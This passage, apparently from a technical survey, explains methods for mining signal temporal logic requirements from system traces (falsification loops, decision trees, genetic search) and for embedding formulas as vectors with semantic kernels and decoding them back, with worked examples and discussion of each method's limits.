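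Some templates are not monotone. In "x stays between p and p + 2", for example, raising p makes the lower limit harder to meet and the upper limit easier. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) prove in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotone. In practice, they check monotonicity with an automated theorem prover, which decided each of their four sample formulas in under 0.15 seconds.

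A tight formula is informative but fragile. "The car never exceeds 200 miles per hour" is robustly true of most cars but uninformative about any particular one. If the threshold is instead the highest speed in the data, a slightly faster drive violates the formula. Asarin and colleagues note that tightness and robustness conflict, and suggest offering users a choice of compromises between them.

### Testing the fit against a model of the system

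If engineers can simulate the system, they can go looking for the faster drive. Jin and colleagues, who worked at Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, built a loop around this idea. It takes a template, a simulation model and at least one trace:

1. Fit the tightest parameters that make the template true on all traces collected so far.
2. Search for an input to the model that produces a trace violating the resulting formula.
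3. If the search finds one, add the trace to the collection and return to step 1. Otherwise, output the formula.

Step 1 uses bisection on one parameter at a time, in an order that the user chooses, and the order can change the result. For a simulated petrol engine, Jin and colleagues fitted a template for how soon and how close to its target the air-fuel ratio settles. The ratio settled to within 0.005 after 1.405 seconds when they prioritized accuracy, and to within 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds when they prioritized speed.

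In step 2, called falsification, the program describes each possible input with a few numbers, such as when the driver presses the throttle and how hard. It picks several random sets of starting values and adjusts each set to try to push the formula's robustness below zero.

Jin and colleagues tested the loop on a model of a car with a four-speed automatic gearbox, using the template "speed always stays below p and engine speed always stays below q". In the simplest setting, the loop stopped after 11 rounds and 120 simulations with limits of 155.5 miles per hour and 4,857 revolutions per minute. These limits are correct, since both maxima occur at full throttle. When they described the input by four numbers instead of one and searched from more starting points, the loop found the same limits but took 2,362 simulations.

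When the loop stops, the formula holds on every collected trace, and tightening it slightly would make it fail on at least one of them. The search has found no violation, but this proves that none exists only for some restricted classes of system.

How much the search can miss is clear from another template for the same gearbox, "after shifting into second gear, the car stays in it for at least t seconds". Jin and colleagues varied only the number of random starting points:

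| Starting points | Simulations | Mined value of t |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

The first result is off by a factor of about 18. This template is hard to falsify because the gear is a whole number, so a small change to the throttle usually leaves the robustness the same and gives the search no direction to follow. The value 0.059 may not be the true minimum either.

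The loop also found a real fault when Jin and colleagues applied it to an industrial model of a diesel engine controller with more than 4,000 blocks. They used a template about how quickly the air pressure settles. After four rounds, the fitted settling time was close to the end of the simulation, and the remaining error was larger than the designers tolerated. The violating trace oscillated without settling. The designers confirmed the fault, which came from a wrong value in a lookup table.

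They could recognise it because they already knew roughly how the pressure should behave. The loop infers formulas from what the model actually does, so someone without that knowledge might have accepted a formula that permits the oscillation. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, in *Mining parametric temporal logic properties in model-based design for cyber-physical systems*, instead infer the parameter ranges for which a system fails to satisfy the template.

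### Growing a decision tree of formulas

All of this requires an engineer who can write the template. If some traces are labeled positive and others negative, a program can learn the formula's structure as well. Early methods enlarged a formula step by step and refitted all its numbers each time, which became harder as the formula grew. *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (Bombara, Vasile and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by fitting one small formula at a time.

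A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions that ends in a label. Here, each question is whether the trace satisfies a simple STL formula. The user supplies a short list of templates, such as "x is always below c between times a and b" or "x is eventually below c between times a and b". At each node, the program fits the parameters of every template and keeps the formula that best separates the two labels. It then splits the traces by whether they satisfy that formula and repeats the process on each group, stopping when nearly all traces in a group have the same label or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

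Suppose there are four accepted and four rejected recordings of a heated room. The formula F≤10 (x ≥ 25) is true of all four accepted recordings and of one rejected recording, in which the room overheats to 31 degrees. A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label:

- Before the split, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5.
- Among the five recordings that satisfy the formula, it is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32.
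- Among the other three, which are all rejected, it is 0.

The average impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2, so the question lowers it by 0.3. A second question, G≤70 (x < 30), then separates the overheated room from the accepted recordings.

Bombara and colleagues adapt such measures to account for robustness, so that among similar splits the program chooses one with a wide margin between the groups. This should help with new traces, since a threshold that barely separates the training data is more likely to misclassify traces outside it.

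To turn a tree into a formula, replace each accepting leaf with "true" and each rejecting leaf with "false". A tree with question φ at the top then becomes

(φ ∧ formula of the "yes" branch) ∨ (¬φ ∧ formula of the "no" branch).

In the example this simplifies to F≤10 (x ≥ 25) ∧ G≤70 (x < 30).

In one case study, Bombara and colleagues report a misclassification rate 20 times lower than the earlier approach's. Their method greedily picks the best question at each step, which does not always produce the best tree. Finding an optimal tree is NP-complete. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) addresses this problem with mixed-integer programming, a general method for optimising over whole and real numbers together.

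In *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, Bombara and Belta (2021) extend the method to traces that arrive over time. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the online version replaces a question in the tree only when the new question is reasonably certain to remain the better choice. This avoids rebuilding the tree for every new trace.

### Enumerating templates

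A decision tree can only combine tests from a given list. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019) instead generates monotone templates from smallest to largest. For each template, the program approximates the boundary of the validity domain by bisection and searches it for the parameters that misclassify the fewest traces. It stops at the first formula whose misclassification rate is below a limit set by the user.

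Fitting takes the most computation, so the program first tries to discard redundant templates. It computes each template's robustness for a sample of parameter values and traces. The resulting table of numbers is the template's signature, and the program skips a template if its signature matches an earlier one's. This resembles the pruning by truth values in LTL enumeration. But two different templates can agree on a finite sample, so the program may discard one that is needed. Saveri and Bortolussi similarly use signatures to remove redundant formulas from a large collection before searching it through embeddings.

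### Genetic search and the separation score G

Genetic search explores large formulas without working through all the smaller ones. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, present a program called ROGE that places no restriction on the STL operators or on how they nest. It scores a formula φ by how far apart its robustness values are on good and bad traces:

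G(φ) is the mean robustness of φ on good traces minus its mean robustness on bad traces, with the difference divided by the sum of the standard deviations of robustness on the two sets.

If the means are 2 and −1 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, then G = (2 − (−1)) ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 2. This means that one robustness value, 1, lies two standard deviations from both means, because 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

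A formula with a high G can still have misplaced thresholds, because it switches from false to true at robustness 0. In the example, 0 is only one standard deviation above the mean of the bad traces, so the formula accepts about 16% of them if robustness is normally distributed. Nenzi and colleagues therefore shift the thresholds after the fit. In a formula without negations, making every predicate stricter by 1 lowers all robustness values by 1, which here reduces the error to about 2% in each group. A high G does not guarantee a low misclassification rate when the values are very unevenly spread, because G does not count errors.

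ROGE looks for a high score in two nested searches. The outer one is a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of templates:

1. Start with simple templates, such as "eventually x > k" or one predicate "until" another, along with some random ones.
2. Fit the parameters of each template to maximise G.
3. Keep the better half, judged by G minus a penalty for size.
4. Create new templates from these, mostly by swapping parts between two of them and occasionally by a random change to one.
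5. Fit the new templates, keep the best of old and new, and repeat from step 3.

The inner search fits the parameters with a form of Bayesian optimization, which doesn't require monotone templates. The program uses the parameter settings tried so far to estimate G for all other settings, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It next tries a setting where the estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest, so it searches both promising and little-explored regions.

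Nenzi and colleagues compared ROGE with the decision-tree program on simulated ship tracks, 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous. In tenfold cross-validation ROGE made no errors, and the trees misclassified about 1%. The formulas differed much more than the error rates. One that ROGE found was

(x₂ > 22.46) U<sub>49–287</sub> (x₁ ≤ 31.65),

where x₁ and x₂ are the ship's coordinates. Normal ships keep x₂ above 22.46 until x₁ has dropped to 31.65. One kind of anomalous ship lets x₂ fall too early, and the other never brings x₁ down far enough. The decision-tree program cannot use "until", and its formula for the same data joined nine "always" and "eventually" clauses with several levels of "and" and "or".

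The second, harder test used 288 airflow recordings from a patient on a ventilator. Half showed breaths in which the patient tried to inhale but failed to trigger the machine. ROGE misclassified 17% of the recordings and the trees 23%. Both programs were given only about the first two seconds of each breath, so that a monitor could raise the alarm early. With whole breaths, rescaled to equal length, the error rates fell to 5% and 7%. Because all the recordings came from one patient, they can't show whether the thresholds would suit anyone else.

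Even this search depends on human input. Nenzi and colleagues report that ROGE can give wrong results if all the initial formulas are random, and compare its simple starting templates to the list of questions in a decision tree.

### Learning what a component needs from its environment

A component may behave correctly only under certain conditions. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) start from a known requirement on a component's output and mine a formula about its input. They call this formula an environment assumption if every input that satisfies it produces an output that satisfies the requirement.

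Their simplest example is a component that delays its input by one second. If its output must be positive from second 1 to second 100, the matching assumption is that the input is positive from second 0 to second 99.

People do not need to label any traces, because the program samples inputs, runs the model on each one, and labels the input good if the output meets the requirement. It then enumerates templates from small to large and fits their parameters with decision trees. When a formula classifies the inputs accurately enough, a falsifier searches for an input that satisfies the formula but leads to a bad output. If it finds one, the enumeration resumes. The formula "false" would pass this check, because no input satisfies it, but it would also reject every good input, so the accuracy condition rules it out.

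Such assumptions could be useful for cars and robots that contain neural networks, because another team could check the assumptions without understanding the network. As with Jin and colleagues' loop, an assumption remains unproven even if the falsifier finds no counterexample.

### Learning the predicates and data transformations

Every method so far starts with a predefined basic vocabulary, usually comparisons of one recorded variable with a constant. This makes some requirements awkward to express. For example, "never step into a hole" relates two positions, the agent's and the hole's, so comparisons with constants can express it only by listing the squares to avoid on one particular map.

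In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) learn part of this vocabulary from the traces. They use a logic that extends LTLf with comparisons between variables and with updates, such as "the new x is the old x plus 1". Their program first looks for functions that explain how each variable changes from one step to the next. Given the changes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, a synthesis tool returns the function x + 1. The program begins with a separate function for each change and merges functions when one can explain several changes. It then rewrites each trace as a list of the updates and comparisons that hold at each step, so that an ordinary LTLf learner can process it.

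One demonstration uses FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a player must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The traces contain only the coordinates of the player, the goal and three holes. From two successful and two failed games, the program learned that the player must eventually reach the goal, but also learned an incorrect rule that the player must never move up. Both formulas fit all four games, but a controller built from them walked straight down into a hole.

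Kouteili and colleagues added that failure to the data and mined again. The new safety rule told the player to avoid two of the holes, and the next controller fell into the third. After one more round, the rule covered all three:

G ¬(player = hole₀ ∨ player = hole₁ ∨ player = hole₂).

The rule compares positions, so it also works on boards of other sizes with the holes in other places. The method won every time on game configurations it had not seen, after 20 or fewer examples. A fourth hole would need a new clause, since the formula refers to each hole separately. The program also needs functions that reproduce every recorded change exactly, which is realistic for a game log but much less so for a noisy sensor.

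## Representing formulas as vectors that preserve meaning

Genetic search makes new formulas by editing the syntax of old ones, but similar syntax is a poor guide to similar meaning. The formulas x ≥ 25 and x ≤ 25 differ in one symbol and agree only when x is 25. G F p and F G p contain the same symbols in a different order, but on an infinite trace the first means that p is true infinitely often and the second that p eventually becomes true and stays true. Formulas that look very different can also mean the same thing, as ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b) and a ∧ b do. Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2016) describe both difficulties in *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*. They trained neural networks to represent equivalence between algebraic or Boolean expressions, even when these look very different.

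An embedding is a vector of real numbers that represents a formula. If formulas with similar meanings have nearby embeddings, a program can search for a requirement in small steps, and a neural network can take a requirement as input. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to measure similarity of meaning without training a network, by evaluating two formulas on the same traces and comparing the results. The resulting similarity score is a semantic kernel.

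### The kernel for propositional logic

The idea is simplest in propositional logic, where a "trace" is a single assignment of true or false to each variable. Saveri and Bortolussi (2023), in *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae*, write φ(τ) = 1 if formula φ is true under assignment τ and φ(τ) = −1 if it is false. Their Boolean kernel is an average product:

k(φ, ψ) = the average of φ(τ) × ψ(τ) over all assignments τ.

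Two variables have four assignments:

| Assignment | a ∧ b | ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b) | a ∨ b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a true, b true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a true, b false | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a false, b true | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a false, b false | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The score of a ∧ b against a ∨ b is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0. Its score against a is (1 − 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The two spellings of "a and b" have identical columns, so they score 1 against each other and get the same score against any third formula.

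Each product is 1 where the formulas agree and −1 where they disagree. The kernel is therefore the share of assignments on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a score of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of assignments. Formulas that score 0 agree on half of the assignments but can still be related, as in the example, where a ∧ b implies a ∨ b. The kernel gives the same score whichever formula comes first, so it cannot show which of two requirements is stricter.

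Every assignment has equal weight, so a single disagreement lowers the score less as the number of variables grows. With ten variables there are 1,024 assignments, and two formulas that differ on exactly one of them score 1,022 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.998.

### The kernel for signals

For STL, Bortolussi and colleagues replace the values 1 and −1 with robustness. They treat a formula φ as a function that takes a trace ξ and returns the number ρ(φ, ξ), its robustness at time 0. The kernel is again an average product, now over a probability distribution μ₀ of traces:

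k(φ, ψ) = ∫ ρ(φ, ξ) ρ(ψ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ).

The integral is needed because there are infinitely many signals. An earlier paper, *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae* (2020), proposed this kind of product.

Suppose for simplicity that only three traces are possible, each with two readings and probability 1/3:

| Trace | Robustness of "always x ≥ 0" | Robustness of "eventually x ≥ 0" | Product |
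|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The kernel is (2 − 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1. The second trace lowers it because that trace satisfies one formula and violates the other.

This raw score depends on units. The formulas x ≥ 0 and 2x ≥ 0 mean the same, but the second has twice the robustness on every trace. Bortolussi and colleagues remove this effect by normalizing:

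k₀(φ, ψ) = k(φ, ψ) ÷ √(k(φ, φ) k(ψ, ψ)).

In the example, each formula scores 2 against itself, so k₀ = 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5. The normalized score lies between −1 and 1.

A further step, the Gaussian kernel, makes the score more sensitive to small differences between similar formulas. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (Candussio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) computes it as exp(−(1 − k₀) ÷ σ²), with σ² = 0.2 by default. A normalized score k₀ of 0.99 then becomes 0.95, 0.9 becomes 0.61, and 0.5 becomes 0.08. However, the kernel hardly distinguishes opposite formulas from unrelated ones, because the Gaussian score is almost 0 both for a formula and its negation (k₀ = −1) and for two formulas with k₀ = 0. The Gaussian step still made predictions about three times as accurate in the experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues.

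Large thresholds cause another problem. If x usually stays between −3 and 3, then "x ≥ 10" and "x ≥ 10,000,000" are both almost always false, but their robustness values differ enormously. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore also use a version of robustness that passes each predicate's margin through tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Both predicates then have a robustness close to −1 on typical traces.

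The score is a kernel in the technical sense used in machine learning. For any formulas φ₁, …, φₙ and any numbers v₁, …, vₙ, the sum of all the terms vᵢvⱼk(φᵢ, φⱼ) equals the average of (v₁ρ(φ₁, ξ) + … + vₙρ(φₙ, ξ))², which cannot be negative. This property lets standard learning algorithms treat each formula as a vector with infinitely many coordinates, one per trace, without ever writing the vector down. They need only the pairwise scores. To predict some quantity for a new formula φ, such an algorithm computes

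α₁k(φ₁, φ) + α₂k(φ₂, φ) + … + αₙk(φₙ, φ),

where φ₁ to φₙ are the training formulas and the weights α come from fitting the known answers.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the kernel by predicting how likely a random system is to satisfy a formula, using only its probabilities of satisfying other formulas. They suggest that a buyer could use this to estimate a product's properties from the producer's guarantees, without running the product. With 1,000 random training formulas and signals of three variables, the median relative error was 0.8%. On single traces, the method predicted with more than 96% accuracy whether a formula was true. It also worked well on three specifications from a competition for tools that search for violations.

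Errors were much larger than the median for formulas that are almost never true. For one formula in a hundred, the error was more than 80 times the true probability. If such a formula describes a failure with a true probability of 0.0001, the prediction could be about 0.008. The absolute error is small, but the prediction is useless to an engineer who must show that the failure is rare.

### Which traces count

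The kernel's results depend on the choice of μ₀, because a disagreement between two formulas affects their score only in proportion to the probability of the traces on which they disagree. Bortolussi and colleagues chose a distribution that favours simple signals, meaning signals that move little in total and seldom change direction. They define it by a recipe for drawing a random trace over 100 time steps:

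1. Draw the starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw a second number from the same distribution and square it. This is the trace's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls.
3. Divide the total variation at random among the 100 steps. To do this, place 99 random points between 0 and the total and use the gaps between neighbouring points as step sizes.
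4. Choose at random whether the trace starts by rising or falling, and reverse its direction at each step with probability 0.1.
5. Join the values with straight lines.

No program can compute the exact integral over such traces for arbitrary formulas, so Bortolussi and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw 10,000 traces, compute both formulas' robustness on each and average the products. They also tried averaging over many starting times instead of using only time 0, but this improved accuracy by less than 10% and made training five times slower.

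Sampling mostly simple signals can hide important differences between formulas. Traces from this distribution rarely come near 8, so the kernel treats "x always stays below 8" and "x always stays below 9" as practically the same requirement. On a trace that peaks at 2, for example, the tanh version gives the two formulas robustness values that differ by about 0.00001. But if x is the pressure in a tank that bursts at 8.5, only the first formula rules out an explosion.

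Sudden events have even less influence. The recipe spreads the movement over 100 steps, so fewer than one trace in 10,000 contains a jump of 1 or more between neighbouring points. A sample of 10,000 traces may well contain none. Two formulas that differ only in how they treat an emergency stop or a short voltage spike could then have the same robustness on every sampled trace.

Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *stl2vec* that the kernel treats formulas as essentially equivalent if they differ only on a few complicated signals. They note that users can change the distribution of signals, for example to the one that produces their own application's data.

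That helps if the default traces look unlike the real ones, but real data can contain very few failures. Suppose two formulas both have robustness 1 on 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely traces. On the last trace, which shows a collision, one formula has robustness −1 and the other has robustness 1. Their normalized similarity is (9,999 − 1) ÷ 10,000 = 0.9998, and their Gaussian similarity is 0.999. If 1 in 10,000 is the true frequency of collisions, switching to the real distribution doesn't change these similarities. The user would have to give collisions extra weight. If the collision trace has 10% of the total weight, the normalized similarity falls to 0.8 and the Gaussian similarity to 0.37. But this requires at least one example of a dangerous trace and someone who recognizes it as dangerous. A falsifier could supply some examples.

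Changing the distribution can also make predictions worse. Bortolussi and colleagues compared the default kernel with kernels based on traces from three simulated random processes. They rescaled each process's traces to the same range as the default traces and found that the default kernel predicted average robustness on those processes better than the custom ones. They explain that the default distribution covers a wide variety of signals, so formulas that are similar but not equivalent still differ on some of them. A narrow distribution contains fewer traces that can separate such formulas. This is a good reason to keep the distribution broad, but rare events barely affect average robustness, so the comparison does not show which distribution is better for distinguishing safety requirements.

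### Coordinates from anchor formulas

The kernel scores pairs of formulas, but many programs need a vector of fixed length. The usual solution is to choose a list of reference formulas ψ₁, …, ψ_D, known as anchors, and represent φ by its similarity to each:

(k(φ, ψ₁), k(φ, ψ₂), …, k(φ, ψ_D)).

*Bridging Logic and Learning* (Candussio, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) uses 512 or 1,024 randomly generated anchors. In their 2024 work on retrieval, Saveri and Bortolussi store such vectors for millions of formulas.

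If there are too few anchors, formulas that differ under the kernel can have the same vector. In the propositional example, if the only anchors are a and b, then a ∧ b and a ∨ b both have the vector (0.5, 0.5). Adding a ∧ b as a third anchor separates them, because their third coordinates are then 1 and 0. Vectors are comparable only if they use the same anchors in the same order.

Random anchors may also be redundant. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest adding formulas one at a time, each clearly different from those already chosen. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method in STELLE, a program that classifies signals. STELLE generates random formulas in batches, computes their robustness on a fixed set of signals and keeps those that behave differently from the formulas it already has. When two candidates behave alike, it keeps the simpler one. This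 produces a varied and readable set, but STELLE is likely to discard a formula that differs from a simpler one only on a rare signal.

STELLE also places recorded signals in the same space as the formulas. For a recorded signal τ, Ferfoglia and colleagues define a function that depends on the distance between τ and any other signal ξ. They use this function in the kernel in place of a formula's robustness to get a score between a signal and a formula. The classifier uses these scores to make its decision and can list the formulas that contributed most. Ferfoglia and colleagues report accuracy competitive with other classifiers on real-world data.

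Candussio and colleagues (2025) write that equivalent formulas always get the same vector, which is one reason why recovering a formula from its vector is difficult. This is true of the Boolean kernel and of STL rewritings that leave robustness unchanged, such as adding two negations. But robustness can depend on how a formula is written, so "x ≥ 2 or not x ≥ 2" and "x ≥ 5 or not x ≥ 5" can have different vectors, although both are true of every signal. Bortolussi and colleagues list a version of robustness that is the same for all equivalent formulas as future work.

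### Fewer dimensions with stl2vec

A thousand anchors give a thousand coordinates, many of them redundant. Saveri and colleagues' stl2vec compresses these coordinates with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Kernel PCA does the same using only pairwise similarities.

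Saveri and colleagues start from 1,000 random formulas and compute the table of their pairwise kernel scores. They centre the table, then compute its eigenvectors, which give the directions of variation, and its eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation each direction captures. A formula's embedding is its position along the first few directions. This doesn't involve training a network.

Few directions capture most of the variation:

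| Variables in the formulas | Directions for over 95% of the variance | Directions for over 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 | 24 | 35 |

To test whether the ten-number embeddings preserve meaning, Saveri and colleagues compared the distance between two formulas' embeddings with the distance between their lists of robustness values on 10,000 random traces. Across all pairs of formulas, the two distances had a correlation of 0.97. However, the traces came from the same default distribution as the kernel, so this test cannot reveal differences that appear only on traces outside that distribution.

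The first five directions also stayed nearly the same when Saveri and colleagues repeated the calculation on 50 sets of random formulas, some with much larger formulas than others. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.95 each time, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. This suggests that the directions depend more on STL and the trace distribution than on the particular formulas in the sample.

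For formulas with n variables, Saveri and colleagues can interpret the first 2n + 1 directions:

- The first direction tracks a formula's median robustness, which is high for formulas that nearly every trace satisfies and low for those that nearly every trace violates.
- The next n directions track, variable by variable, how similar a formula is to formulas whose robustness varies widely between traces.
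- The n directions after that track how much each variable matters. Saveri and colleagues measure this by setting one variable to zero throughout and recording how much the robustness changes.

A contradiction and a formula that is always true illustrate the first two groups. "x is always at least 0, and at some point x is below 0" has a first coordinate of −0.064, close to the bottom of the usual range of about −0.07 to 0.07. "x is always at least 0, or at some point x is at most 0" has a first coordinate of 0.059, close to the top. Both second coordinates are near zero because the robustness of these formulas varies little. Someone with only the vector could therefore guess that the requirement is impossible or trivial.

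These interpretations still hold well when the default distribution is modified to have more movement or more changes of direction. They hold less well on traces from a simulated epidemic, where the correlation for the first direction stayed at 0.98 but the medians for the other two groups exceeded only 0.53 and 0.57.

The directions that capture 95% of the variance in the embeddings leave out details that matter for predicting how a requirement behaves. When Saveri and colleagues used the embeddings to predict the probability that a formula is true, accuracy kept improving up to about 300 directions. With only the directions they could interpret, the relative error was about 25%, and nobody has yet described the remaining directions in words.

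Compressing the kernel scores can also help. In an experiment with a generative model that produced signals to satisfy a given requirement, the median probability that a signal did so was 95% with embeddings of 250 numbers and 73% with the full 1,000 kernel scores.

### A neural network that imitates the kernel

Computing kernel embeddings requires evaluating every new formula on thousands of traces. Candussio and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a Transformer to convert a formula's text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They train the network to reduce the squared difference between the dot product of two formulas' vectors and the Gaussian kernel score for that pair, across all pairs in a training batch. Pairs with the largest errors get extra weight, up to a limit.

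Candussio and colleagues generated the dataset's 3.3 million formulas by altering an existing collection. About 10% are more complicated rewritings with the same meaning. Another 43% keep the structure but change thresholds or time bounds, and nearly all the rest combine both kinds of change. The network therefore has many examples of equivalent formulas that look different and of similar-looking formulas with different meanings.

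Candussio and colleagues then tested it on three kinds of formula pairs. One kind, the lookalikes, had very similar text but a kernel score below 0.7.

| Pairs of formulas | Average network similarity | Average kernel similarity | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.034 |
| Lookalike, with different meanings | 0.308 | 0.225 | 0.112 |
| Random | 0.182 | 0.170 | 0.072 |

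The network clearly separates equivalent pairs from lookalikes, so it does much more than compare text. But its errors are largest on lookalikes, and on average it rates them as too similar, which suggests that wording still has some influence on its ratings. Lookalikes are common in requirements work because engineers revising a specification often change just one threshold or operator.

The savings depend on how many traces the kernel uses. Candussio and colleagues computed embeddings for 2,000 formulas on a high-end graphics processor:

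| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 500 traces | 2.2 s | 5 GB |
| Kernel, 4,000 traces | 8.4 s | 32 GB |
| Kernel, 16,000 traces | 48.9 s | 123 GB |
| Network | 2.2 s | about 2 GB |

With 500 traces, the network saves memory but no time. The network's advantage is larger when a program also needs the similarity of every pair among the 2,000 formulas. With 16,000 traces, this took 435 seconds with the kernel and 2.3 seconds with the network. These figures exclude the time to train the network.

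Predictions from the network's vectors are less accurate than predictions from the kernel's. Candussio and colleagues trained the same small predictor on each kind of vector. For a formula's average robustness, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.910 with the network's vectors and 0.999 with the kernel's, and the average errors were 0.399 and 0.064. For the probability that a formula is true, the average error was 0.062 with the network's vectors and 0.023 with the kernel's. An error of 0.062 may be acceptable when searching a large collection for similar requirements, but it is far too large for judging whether a failure is rare enough.

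The network also makes it harder to change the trace distribution. With the kernel, a user who wants to give more weight to collisions can draw new traces and recompute the scores. The network takes only the formula as input and has learned similarities under one fixed distribution, so a new distribution requires new kernel scores and further training.

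## Turning a vector back into a formula

When a program searches for a requirement among embeddings, it finds a vector, such as a list of 1,000 numbers. A monitor cannot check a trace against that vector, so the vector must first be turned back into a formula. Kernel researchers call this the pre-image problem. *Multi-view Kernel PCA for Time series Forecasting* (2023) describes it as ill-posed because a vector may have no pre-image, or more than one.

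Formulas have both difficulties. Under the Boolean kernel, a ∧ b and ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b) share a vector, so no decoder can tell which of them somebody originally wrote. This does no harm if the user cares only about the meaning. Vectors that belong to no formula are a bigger problem. Take two variables and the anchors a, b and a ∧ b:

| Formula | Similarity to a | Similarity to b | Similarity to a ∧ b |
|---|---|---|---|
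| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a ∧ b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a ∨ b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The point halfway between a and b is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and no formula has this vector. Two variables allow only 16 different meanings, so at most 16 points in the space belong to formulas. The closest formulas are a ∧ b and a ∨ b, each at distance 0.5. They disagree on half of all assignments, and the vector gives no reason to prefer either one.

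STL formulas have adjustable thresholds, so infinitely many vectors correspond to formulas. But Candussio and colleagues (2025) suggest that these vectors lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and that vectors off this surface correspond to no real requirement.

General methods for turning a vector back into the object it represents don't carry over easily to logic. *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA* (N'konzi and Klus, 2026) reviews methods that search numerically for an approximate pre-image and methods that train a second model to map vectors back. It also derives a direct solution, which builds the answer as a weighted combination of the training examples. This suits images, which can be averaged, but not formulas, because 0.3 times "always x ≥ 2" plus 0.7 times "eventually x ≥ 4" is not a formula.

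A decoder that turns a vector into a logical formula must choose among discrete expressions. Its output must be grammatical and give nearly the same verdicts as those the vector encodes. Following the grammar does not ensure that the output makes sense. *Grammar Variational Autoencoder* (2017) describes a decoder that follows the grammar of a chemical notation but can still produce an oxygen atom bonded to three others, which is chemically impossible. Similarly, x ≥ 5 ∧ x < 5 is grammatical, but no signal satisfies it.

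### A graph autoencoder for propositional formulas

Saveri and Bortolussi (2023) trained an encoder and a decoder together, in a design called a graph variational autoencoder. It treats a formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and variables at the ends. The encoder works through the tree node by node, a method adapted from *D-VAE* (2019), and outputs a normal distribution over vectors of 56 numbers. The program draws a vector from this distribution, and the decoder tries to rebuild the tree from it:

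1. A small network converts the vector into a starting state.
2. Another network uses the current state to give each possible node type (the operators and the variables) a probability, and the program draws one.
3. The program updates the state with the new node.
4. It moves to the next open position in the tree. "And" and "or" each open two positions, "not" opens one and a variable opens none.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no position is open.

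For ¬(open ∧ heating), the decoder would choose "not", then "and", then the two variables, and stop. The rule about open positions makes every finished tree a grammatical formula. The only invalid outputs are trees that reach the 30-node limit with positions still open.

Saveri and Bortolussi trained the model on 4,000 random formulas. With five variables, these had about 18 nodes on average. For each of 300 test formulas, they drew ten vectors from the encoder's distribution and decoded each one ten times. About 94% of the resulting trees were identical to the original. When they removed the grammar rules from the decoder, the share fell to 33%.

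Exact reconstruction is possible here because the encoder takes the formula's syntax as input. It can give a ∧ b and ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b) different vectors, which the semantic kernel cannot. The 94% therefore measures how well the model recovers a syntax tree that its encoder was given as input. In requirement mining, people don't have the tree yet and have only some idea of how the formula should behave.

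For that case, Saveri and Bortolussi built a second version that also receives the formula's kernel embedding, compressed to 100 numbers. Given both the tree and the embedding, it reproduced exactly the same tree 87% of the time. They then supplied only the embedding and drew the other 56 numbers at random from a distribution that the model had learned to associate with it. Formulas decoded from the same embedding had an average kernel score of 0.80 with each other, or about 90% agreement, compared with 0.17, or about 58% agreement, for random pairs. The embeddings of the decoded formulas were on average 6.3 away from the requested one, compared with 18.7 between random formulas.

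So the embedding steers the decoder towards the right meaning, but not precisely. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, so at 90% agreement the original and decoded formulas differ on about three of them. The difference is serious if one of those three is "door open and heating on".

Saveri and Bortolussi call the model a proof of concept and say its main bottleneck is scaling beyond five variables. It had particular trouble putting variables in the right places. They tried reconstructing the shape of each formula's tree first and then filling in the variables with a separate network, but the completed formulas still disagreed with the originals on 12% of assignments at five variables and 17% at ten.

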